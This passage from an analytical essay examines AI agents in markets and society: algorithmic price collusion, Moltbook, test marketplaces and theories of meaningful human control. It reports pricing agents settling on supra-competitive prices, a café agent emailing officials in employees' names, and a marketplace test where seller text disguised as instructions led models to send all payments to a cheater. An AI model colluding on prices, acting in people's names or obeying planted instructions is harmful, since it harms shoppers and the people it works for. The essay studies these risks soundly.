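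Calvano and his colleagues concede part of the objection in a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, acknowledging that programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible. They call this spurious and reserve "genuine" for cases where the programs have learned to punish a price cut. In their original experiment, the programs responded to a forced price cut and then returned to the old price. This is evidence of genuine collusion, since programs that had merely failed to discover low prices would have no reason to respond that way. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that, in some runs, more advanced programs learned high prices much faster than Calvano's, and each program's strategy was the best response to the other's. Neither program could have done better by changing its strategy, so the high price was not a mistake by either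 one.

The reply works for those runs but not for all algorithmic collusion, and it fits the language-model agents poorly. Their retaliation was too mild to make undercutting unprofitable, so a more capable agent might discover that cutting prices is profitable. Shoppers pay the same under either explanation, but better learning would lower prices that are high by mistake and might sustain those that retaliation supports.

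### A law about agreements

Competition law mostly forbids agreements. The American Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and European law requires an agreement or at least a concerted practice. A baker who sees a rival's price across the street and decides not to undercut it breaks neither law. This is sensible because a court could hardly order her to charge less than she thinks wise, and shops have to watch each other's prices to compete.

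Two agents that have learned only from prices have done no more than this baker. Prosecutors will find no meeting, no email and nobody whose intentions they can examine. Timo Klein, an economist whom Fish and colleagues quote, expects such cases to be very difficult to prosecute because a firm may not know what strategy its program has learned. Asking the software does not help, since ChatGPT replied that it would not lead a seller into collusion when Fish and colleagues asked, and a merchant could rely on that answer in good faith.

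American officials want firms to take more responsibility for their pricing software. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But no general rule forbids a program from learning to avoid price cuts, so a firm whose program does this is not necessarily breaking a rule.

The best-known case was easier to bring because it involved people who had chosen to share data. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their rents and leases, and that its software used this data to recommend prices to all of them. They could treat the landlords' dealings with RealPage as unlawful agreements, much as if the landlords had all given their figures to the same consultant. In November 2025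 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The software would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old.

States have passed laws aimed at similar software. Since December 2025, New York has restricted landlords' use of programs that combine data from several owners to recommend rents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends, and it makes lawsuits over such conduct harder to dismiss at the start.

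These laws deal with software that several firms share. They probably don't cover two bakeries whose separate agents watch the prices in each other's shop windows. It is less clear whether they apply when both agents run on the same language model, perhaps with the same instructions copied from the internet, but California's ban on shared algorithms would still apply only if there were a conspiracy.

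In 2018 Harrington proposed that the law forbid certain pricing programs, even when sellers had made no agreement. An investigator can test a program by showing it a price cut and seeing how it responds, whereas she cannot rerun a person's thoughts. This approach suits a program with a fixed table very well. A language-model agent is harder to test because a sentence in the owner's instructions can change its prices, so the investigator would have to test the model and instructions together and repeat the test after every update. A test for punishment alone might also pass agents like Fish's, which kept prices high with hardly any punishment.

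### Whose control

Suppose the two bakeries' agents settle on $1.79 a loaf, 32 cents above the competitive price. Both owners earn more than they would under competition. They can read every price, rewrite the agents' instructions and switch the agents off, and the agents are making money as the owners asked. By most ordinary standards, the software is under human control. The shoppers pay the higher price and can't change the instructions. To them, $1.79 is simply what bread costs, much as in Marx's account of commodity fetishism, although here two identifiable people could change the price tomorrow.

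So it matters which humans have control. Giving the owners more of it could even hurt the shoppers, because an owner who understood her agent perfectly could pick the wording that leads to the highest prices, which she can now do only by accident. The shoppers would be better off with a new bakery down the road, or a regulator with the power to test agents.

The owners also have less control than one might infer from their profits. Suppose one of them would refuse if her rival proposed that they both charge $1.79. Her agent has brought about much the same result without telling her, and she might be ashamed to learn of it. The agent pursues profit, as she wanted, but not fair dealing, which she also wanted but never thought to write down. If she finds out, she can tell the agent to compete, but she may then lose money, and her rival's agent may match her price cuts until neither bakery earns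 more than before.

A regulator would first need searchable records like those of the stock exchanges, and bakeries do not keep such records for outsiders. Germany's petrol prices are public, and Assad and colleagues could not have found the higher margins without them. But a public feed of every price change also gives a station's software the data it needs to detect a rival's price cut and respond to it within minutes.

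## Agents among themselves: the network Moltbook and a test marketplace

On Moltbook, a website that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026, agents do little except write to each other. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular subjects, but only agents are supposed to write there, while people watch. It seemed a good place to find out whether agents left to themselves would develop a social life.

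### How an agent joined and posted

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how such an agent joined. The owner installed a file of instructions from Moltbook. The agent registered itself, and the owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. The agent also added Moltbook to its list of scheduled tasks. Every 30 minutes, it fetched another file from Moltbook's server and followed its instructions to look at new posts, perhaps comment on one, and perhaps write its own.

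Owners also influenced what their agents wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that each agent has configuration files, written by a person, that set its beliefs, personality and topics. Some owners specify these in detail, while others give the agent considerable freedom. An agent that posts while nobody is watching may therefore still be repeating opinions its owner wrote into those files.

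The timer gave Moltbook unusual power over other people's software. When Moltbook redesigned the file in early March, daily posts fell by half. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored a general request to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Owners could still switch off their own agents, but whoever ran the website could redirect many thousands of agents by editing one document.

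### Religions and manifestos

Within days, screenshots from Moltbook had spread around the world. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), they seemed to show agents debating whether they were conscious, declaring humanity obsolete and inventing a secret language. Agents also seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, whose first post announced that 63 seats for prophets were still free. An early study by Lin and colleagues, which Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise, concluded that agents had organised themselves into communities around shared themes without human intervention. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines are supposed to surpass human understanding.

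A security firm had already found that human users took part in interactions on Moltbook, but some researchers accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop".

### The people behind the accounts

The firm Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its whole database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple program. People could also post under an agent's name, because Moltbook could not check whether a poster was an AI. Wiz was also able to alter others' posts.

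Journalists traced some of the most alarming posts to people. Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'* cites MIT Technology Review's finding that a human wrote the widely shared post in which agents demanded private spaces away from human observers. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several other famous screenshots showed posts that came from human marketing accounts or had never existed on the site.

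These cases don't show how much of the ordinary traffic came from people. Li tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. An agent that acts on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person who tells an agent to post does so whenever they feel like it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li counts accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

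Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest unclear. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos, to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first Crustafarian post came from an account with irregular timing. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the unclear middle range, but Li attributes the manifestos to people because their share of posts dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

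The percentages are less reliable than they appear. An agent that checks the site every half hour but posts only selectively would have irregular gaps with no human involved, and a person could schedule posts at regular intervals. Li found no link between an account's timing and promotional or other suspicious wording, so the main test of the method is the 44-hour shutdown that followed the breach. But Li writes in one place that the human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the timer-driven ones did. Li also thinks the absurd humour of the Crustafarian announcement suggests a human author, but language models readily produce such humour.

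The safest conclusion is that people could write anything on Moltbook under an agent's name and that some did, but nobody can reliably say how often. Moltbook also guided what genuine agents wrote. Many posts referred to "my human", which some readers found touching or sinister, but Moltbook had suggested in its instructions that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

### How much conversation there was

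Few posts led to an exchange, whoever wrote them. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Half the posts that drew a comment had one within 55 seconds, but 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the discussions they start. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply. A trained classifier found that nearly two-thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post above them. The collection missed some replies deep inside long discussions, so these figures may slightly understate how much agents talked, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

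Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found much the same in the first three and a half days, when 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and 34.1 per cent of all messages were exact copies of others. Studies disagree more about reciprocity, the share of cases in which an agent has also responded to an agent that responded to it. Holtz puts it at 19.7 per cent, Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3 and Li at 1.1. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Li counts only comments on each other's posts while Holtz counts replies of any kind. All three figures are below the 22 to 60 per cent that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for human networks.

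However, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia and two colleagues (2026) studied about 185,000 active agents and found several patterns familiar from human communities. For example, a few agents and posts attract most of the activity, and interest in a post fades about as fast as it does among humans. But Holtz points out that this kind of concentration also appears in many networks that involve no social life.

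*MoltNet* (2026) has stronger counter-evidence, based on a month of activity by 148,000 agents. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and they objected when others broke a community's customs. Hostile comments early in a discussion made later ones more hostile. Something like social pressure therefore existed on Moltbook, but it can't have been common if Zerhoudi and colleagues are right that only 0.01 per cent of the links between messages express conflict. Agents can also react to one another in this way without forming lasting ties, and *MoltNet* reports that they tended to drop out of quarrels.

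Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI research division, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. At the time, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and 2 million posts. Garcia's latest count is over 4 million posts, so agents apparently kept posting after the sale and after most of the audience had left.

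The agents on Moltbook had little reason to deal with one another, because none of them had anything another needed. This may matter more than any lack of sociability. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents at a time into small simulated worlds where they could talk, vote and give each other energy, which they used up by acting. In a world without work, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. In 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving a limited number of tasks, they made 86 transfers, some of them loans. In four more worlds where energy was worthless, they made one transfer in total. A market, where each side wants something from the other, is therefore a better test of how agents deal with one another than a forum.

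### Microsoft's test marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes such a market, built at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents shopped for simulated customers and 300 agents sold for simulated businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted flautas at a place with outdoor seating, her agent searched a directory, asked the restaurants it chose about prices and seating, received offers and paid for one. No human took part once the market had started.

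The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets all of the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the dishes she wants. Suppose she wants flautas and outdoor seating. If flautas cost $11 on average, they are worth $22 to her. An agent that buys them for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating earns her a benefit of $12. An agent that buys them for $8 at a restaurant without it loses her $8, because an order that misses a requirement counts as worthless to her. The best possible result for the whole market is the total benefit when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all her requirements.

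When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this best result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores everything else, so talking to the sellers evidently helped.

A wider choice made the outcome worse. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of 3, total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the smallest drop, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. These models therefore did not deliver the expected advantage of a shopping agent, which is that it will compare a hundred shops when a person would give up after three.

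Many of the agents did not compare offers. They chose the first to arrive in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and rarely the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although in their mildest case the first offer was chosen 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold difference. They also seem to have used identical businesses for this test, in which case customers lost nothing when their agents took the first offer. The test does show that agents didn't wait to see whether a better offer was coming. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit contributed to the losses when agents had many businesses to choose from, because early offers then came more often from unsuitable ones.

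If people in the bakery's town sent agents like these to buy bread, the owner would gain less from baking a better rye loaf than from software that answers half a second sooner than the shop across the street. Once every shop answered instantly, the order of replies would be close to random, and the quality of the rye would still have little effect on sales. No customer would have asked her agent to reward speed. A person in a hurry has a reason to take the first decent offer, but an agent loses almost nothing by waiting a few seconds.

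Some agents also fell for dishonest sellers. The researchers had businesses describe themselves with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and the disguised instructions often got them to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. Fake reviews fool people too, but text posing as a system command doesn't work on human shoppers.

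The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may compare offers more carefully. Earlier purchases in the test market also had no effect on later ones. In a real market, a customer who got a bad meal would not send her agent back to that restaurant, and a restaurant that cheated would eventually get a bad reputation.

### A market with people's own belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Each had a budget of $100. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods. One agent had bought a snowboard identical to one its employee already owned.

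Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

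The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed, rating their deals about as fair as the others did. The averages were 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in these two runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that chance could explain. This makes it harder to rely on customers to keep their agents in check, since people are unlikely to correct a bad bargain that looks like a good one.

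Instructions about how to bargain had little effect. Agents told to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for what their owners had originally asked for. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, a few words of instruction changed prices considerably, but those agents set prices over hundreds of rounds instead of haggling over a single sale.

Almost half of the participants said they would pay for such a service, but their enthusiasm proves little because they were volunteers who work for Anthropic, which makes the agents and gave them the money to spend. The finding about unequal agents is more credible because Anthropic assigned the models at random and because the result is unfavorable to its cheaper product.

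### Whether people lose touch with one another

Moltbook is a poor example of machines taking over human relations, because people had so large a part in it. Readers mistook people's acts for those of machines. The opposite mistake was possible at the café in Stockholm, where the agent emailed officials in its employees' names. Both mistakes make it harder to hold anyone responsible. *When Agents Talk* points out that an owner can configure an agent to spread spam or manipulate others, and if the public believes that agents do such things on their own, nobody will look for the owner.

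The illusion has something in common with commodity fetishism, since people performing for other people looked like machines dealing with one another. But Marx thought people would remain subject to market prices even after they understood where those prices came from, whereas much of the illusion about Moltbook ended as soon as the facts came out. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had called the site one of the most incredible things he had seen, soon called it "a dumpster fire". No label clears up the confusion about market prices, but a reliable label on each post written by a person would have prevented most of the confusion about Moltbook.

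There is also no sign that the agents' conversations replaced conversations between people. People had not been discussing Crustafarianism before January 2026, and for a week or two the site gave many of them something to talk about. The studies of Moltbook count posts and replies, so they cannot show whether owners spent less time with other people as a result. Such agents might do more damage on a forum meant for people, where a newcomer who asked for advice would get an answer within a minute from an agent that never came back to see how things had turned out.

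Shopping agents are a more serious case because they do something that people used to do with one another. A customer may buy from a bakery because the rye is good, but also because the owner once saved a loaf for her mother, or because the shop across the street treats its staff badly. The formula in *Magentic Marketplace* does not include such reasons, so an agent that followed it perfectly would leave the bakery over a difference of ten cents. The researchers could have added a bonus for loyalty, so the test shows that somebody has to write such reasons in, not that delegation must drive them out. A shopper who goes herself does not need to think of them in advance, because seeing the owner is enough to remind her.

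One participant in *Project Deal* did include such a reason, telling Claude that he would be trading with colleagues and wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". His agent could be polite for him, but orders to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices, so his colleagues may have got much the same deal from him as from someone who had given those orders. Even if the agent had offered generous prices, it isn't obvious that his colleagues would have owed that kindness to him. They might reasonably feel grateful that he had asked for it, though less than if he had seen for himself that a colleague badly wanted the bicycle and taken ten dollars off.

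The same experiment brought some people together. One employee's agent offered a day with her dog, and another's accepted after the two agents had a long and partly invented exchange about moving house. The two people and the dog then met. All the buyers and sellers also met at the end to swap their goods, so the agents had replaced only the haggling, which many people dislike. However, these were colleagues who would have seen each other anyway, and a courier service could have made meeting unnecessary.

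To find out whether agents displace everyday relationships, researchers would have to follow households for months after they hand their shopping over to agents, and record whom they no longer talk to and how they use the time they save. *Magentic Marketplace* had no people in it, and *Project Deal* lasted a week, with participants asked about their bargains, not their friendships. The answer probably depends on what the agent replaces. Someone who already orders bread through an app would lose almost no human contact. A pensioner who goes to the bakery partly to chat would lose much more if his daughter set up an agent to have the bread delivered, though both of them might consider it a help.

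## Meaningful human control: the main reply and its tests

Defenders of agents can accept most of the evidence about shops, platforms and markets and still hold that people can delegate a decision without losing control of it. Their argument depends on what control consists of. They call the kind they want to keep "meaningful human control", a phrase popularized by the campaign against autonomous weapons.

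### From British drones to the UN

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-law group Article 36, welcomes the promise but asks the government to explain what it means. The group expects people will always set some limits on a weapon's mission, but argues that this alone is not enough human control.

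Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. An operator would need to know what is in the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target and what the attack will do. She would also have to start the attack deliberately and answer for the result. In a briefing for MPs, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

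Some weapons, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, already fired without anyone choosing each target. Their defenders argued that people controlled them by understanding what the sensors reacted to and deciding where and for how long to switch them on. Article 36 did not reject this argument, but it wanted the government to say how tight such limits had to be. The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* points out that this left it unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

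Governments have discussed the matter in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. By December 2025, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states would limit a weapon's types of target, its area of operation, its running time and the number of attacks it could make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a human, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time.

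States disagreed about what "context-appropriate" meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked whether the word allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. The report affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on changes. According to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. According to another United Nations transcript,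 Turkey said that the wording does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Governments have agreed that human control is necessary but not on what it means. The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

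### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential definition, which it draws from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise an excellent reason to go out and still be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person acts on reasons that are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines through which people act, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

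Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what would happen if things were different. For a system that a commander uses to attack a building, it might run as follows:

1. If children were in the building, the system would register that they were.
2. If there were no children, it would register that too.
3. If what it registered gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, it would call off the attack.

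A system can give the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. It did this because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

Under the tracing test, a machine's acts must trace back to at least one person who designed, deployed or used it. That person must understand what the machine can do, what its use may lead to, and that others can justifiably hold them responsible. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because his condition traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

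The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Everyone means well and the necessary knowledge exists, but no individual both knows the weapon's limits and expects to answer for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore find a responsibility gap in this case.

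In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Spreen (2023) reaches a related conclusion from Luhmann's theory of society. He argues that accountability belongs to social roles and the communication that goes with them, so a machine's processes cannot replace it. His example is the German army's code of leadership, which allows a soldier to refuse an order that violates human dignity. An order therefore relieves neither the officer who gives it nor the soldier who receives it of moral questions. A person who supervises software would need a similar freedom to refuse.

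### Pressing "approve" and being absent

Suppose the bakery's agent asks the owner to approve every flour order, and she taps "approve" thirty times a week while serving customers. The request shows a price and a delivery date. If inspectors had found mould at the mill, she would have a good reason to refuse, but she would not learn of it from the screen and would approve the order as usual. So her approval does not make the orders track her reasons. Tracing may also fail, because she does not know how the agent tends to go wrong, and the engineers who have some idea have never heard of her bakery and assume she is checking.

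Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a human's presence is not enough for meaningful control. The person may lack information or options, influence only a minor part of the process, or be unable to react properly in the circumstances. Someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on has causal control, since nothing happens without the push, but not the rational control that responsibility requires.

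A system can also meet both conditions when nobody is there. Suppose a simple program at a bakery halves the price of each loaf ten hours after it leaves the oven, because the owner thinks nobody should pay full price for old bread. She has tested the program, knows it fails if someone forgets to scan a tray, and refunds customers when that happens. On Sunday evening it marks down the last rye loaves while she is asleep. The program responds to the bread's age, which is the fact she cares about, and she understands the program and takes responsibility for it. People had similar control over the software that paused futures trading in May 2010, since they had decided beforehand what should trigger the pause.

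The claim that nobody needs to be there is more controversial for weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control can be far away, but they doubt that procedures are enough, because a general may be unable to make all the judgments that the rules require of her. They cite the war crimes lawyer Dan Saxon's list of what she would have to judge beforehand, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could deactivate it at once.

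### The bakery's agent

A language-model agent is better at tracking than older software. If the owner writes that the miller is ill and that she wants to keep buying from him until spring even if he charges more, the agent will probably do so. A stock-ordering program from 2006 had no place to enter such a reason.

But these agents also respond to the wrong things, as the wolf program did to snow. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prices depended more on the wording of the instructions than on how much the agents were told to value future profit. An owner who tries a few instructions and likes the results cannot be sure that the agent is responding to what she meant. To check, she would have to change the reason while keeping the wording similar, and then reword the instructions without changing the reason.

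Tracing is harder still. The owner needs to know what the agent can do and what could come of it, though she does not have to explain why it chose a mill two hundred kilometres away on a given Tuesday. Even the developers of a language model know this only in part. She can make up for some of her ignorance by limiting what the agent may do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. The owner could likewise let the agent buy only from three mills she has visited and change the price of a loaf by at most ten per cent. She would then have far fewer consequences to understand, but the agent would be less useful.

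None of this guarantees the bakers anything, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant human reasons but leave open whose reasons these are. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. An owner who wants the cheapest legal roster and gets it is in control in the same sense. This control makes it possible to hold the owner responsible, but that helps the bakers only if they have some way to do so.

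### Four properties for designers

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that people can design for:

- **A defined moral domain.** The designers specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them. The bakery's agent could order flour by itself, for example, but never refuse a request for sick leave.
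- **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The people and the system need an adequate understanding of each other and of the task. The agent in the Stockholm café, which ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove, did not have one.
- **Responsibility that matches power.** Nobody should bear more responsibility for the system than their ability and authority to control it justify.
- **Links between acts.** People should be able to connect what the system does with the acts of humans who know that they are morally responsible.

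The list is more useful than the two conditions alone because people can check a real business against it. For example, if the café's owners had blamed the baristas for the canned tomatoes, they would have violated the requirement that responsibility match power, since nobody had hired the baristas to supervise the agent.

The moral domain is the hardest to specify because the designers have to know in advance which situations are morally significant. The owner might list sick leave and allergies but forget the pensioner who comes late for his loaf. She could tell the agent to ask her whenever a case seems delicate, but then she would also have to test how well it recognises delicate cases.

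### The duty of oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this idea a legal duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

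The Act treats software as high-risk if, among other things, it allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A bakery agent that gave the best shifts to the most punctual staff would probably fall under Article 14, but one that only priced bread would not. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review.

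Human oversight in this legal sense differs from meaningful human control. A provider can build an excellent stop button and a clear display, but the system is not under meaningful control if its overseer never looks at the display. The program that marks down old bread has no overseer and is still under meaningful control. Article 14 mainly secures the opportunity to control a system, which helps little if people cannot act on it.

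### Whether people can do the overseeing

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot oversee government algorithms in the way policies require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries and found that they assume abilities people do not have. In the research he reviews, people who receive automated advice often fail to notice when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Explanations of how the software works have not reliably solved this problem, and can make people trust bad advice more.

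Green also thinks that oversight policies do harm. They let an agency introduce an otherwise unacceptable algorithm because a person supposedly checks it, and if the check fails, the agency can say that a human made the decision. Green writes about governments, but the same concern applies to Uber. A team in Kraków reviewed the company's dismissals, and the Amsterdam appeal court thought the team's role might be merely symbolic.

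Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that Green's evidence counts against placing one person at the end of an automated process, which they never considered sufficient. Control can come earlier, when people decide what a system is for, restrict where it operates and test how it behaves there. A regulator could spend six months testing a rostering agent, rather than having four seconds to spot a mistake. Green proposes something similar himself, since he would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

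This reply is convincing, but if a person at the end of the process does not create control, its defenders have to say that many systems that companies describe as having a human in the loop are not under meaningful control. Early control also depends on people's judgement. The engineers who test an agent can trust it too much, just as its users can, and they cannot test situations they have not thought of. But they have more time than a tired reviewer with a queue of cases and, unlike the reviewer, they can repeat an experiment.

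People control many things without fully understanding them. A baker can control an oven without knowing much thermodynamics because he knows what it does at each setting and how it fails. So our incomplete understanding of language models does not by itself make tracing impossible, though some critics would say it does. An agent is harder to control because it has no list of settings, so its owner's experience of the past month may be a poor guide to how it will handle a new kind of request. This is a reason to give it narrower tasks and, in some businesses, not to use it.

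### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a different worry, that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

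One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes obscures the role of automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

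A demand for tracing might seem to invite such treatment, because it requires that the outcome always lead back to a human. The bakery's owner could appoint the head baker to oversee the rosters. He would get a message at ten in the evening asking him to approve one, with no explanation of how the agent had weighed people's requests and no permission to exceed the wage limit. If the roster then left the ovens unattended on a Monday, the owner could blame him for approving it.

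Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good answer in principle. They discuss pilots whose aircraft steer themselves away from a collision, and argue that a pilot should check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for that check, and if he cannot act through no fault of his own, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. By this standard the head baker fails the tracing condition, so despite his approval the owner can blame only herself. They see the purpose of tracing as having people who are able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens.

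In practice, the owner or a company's lawyers will usually be the first to decide who was in charge. The philosophical standard protects operators only if someone independent applies it by asking what they knew and were allowed to do. The Amsterdam appeal court asked what Uber's reviewers had done, and the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from punishing overseers for overriding a decision. Operators in most other jobs have no comparable protection.

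### What users of agents do

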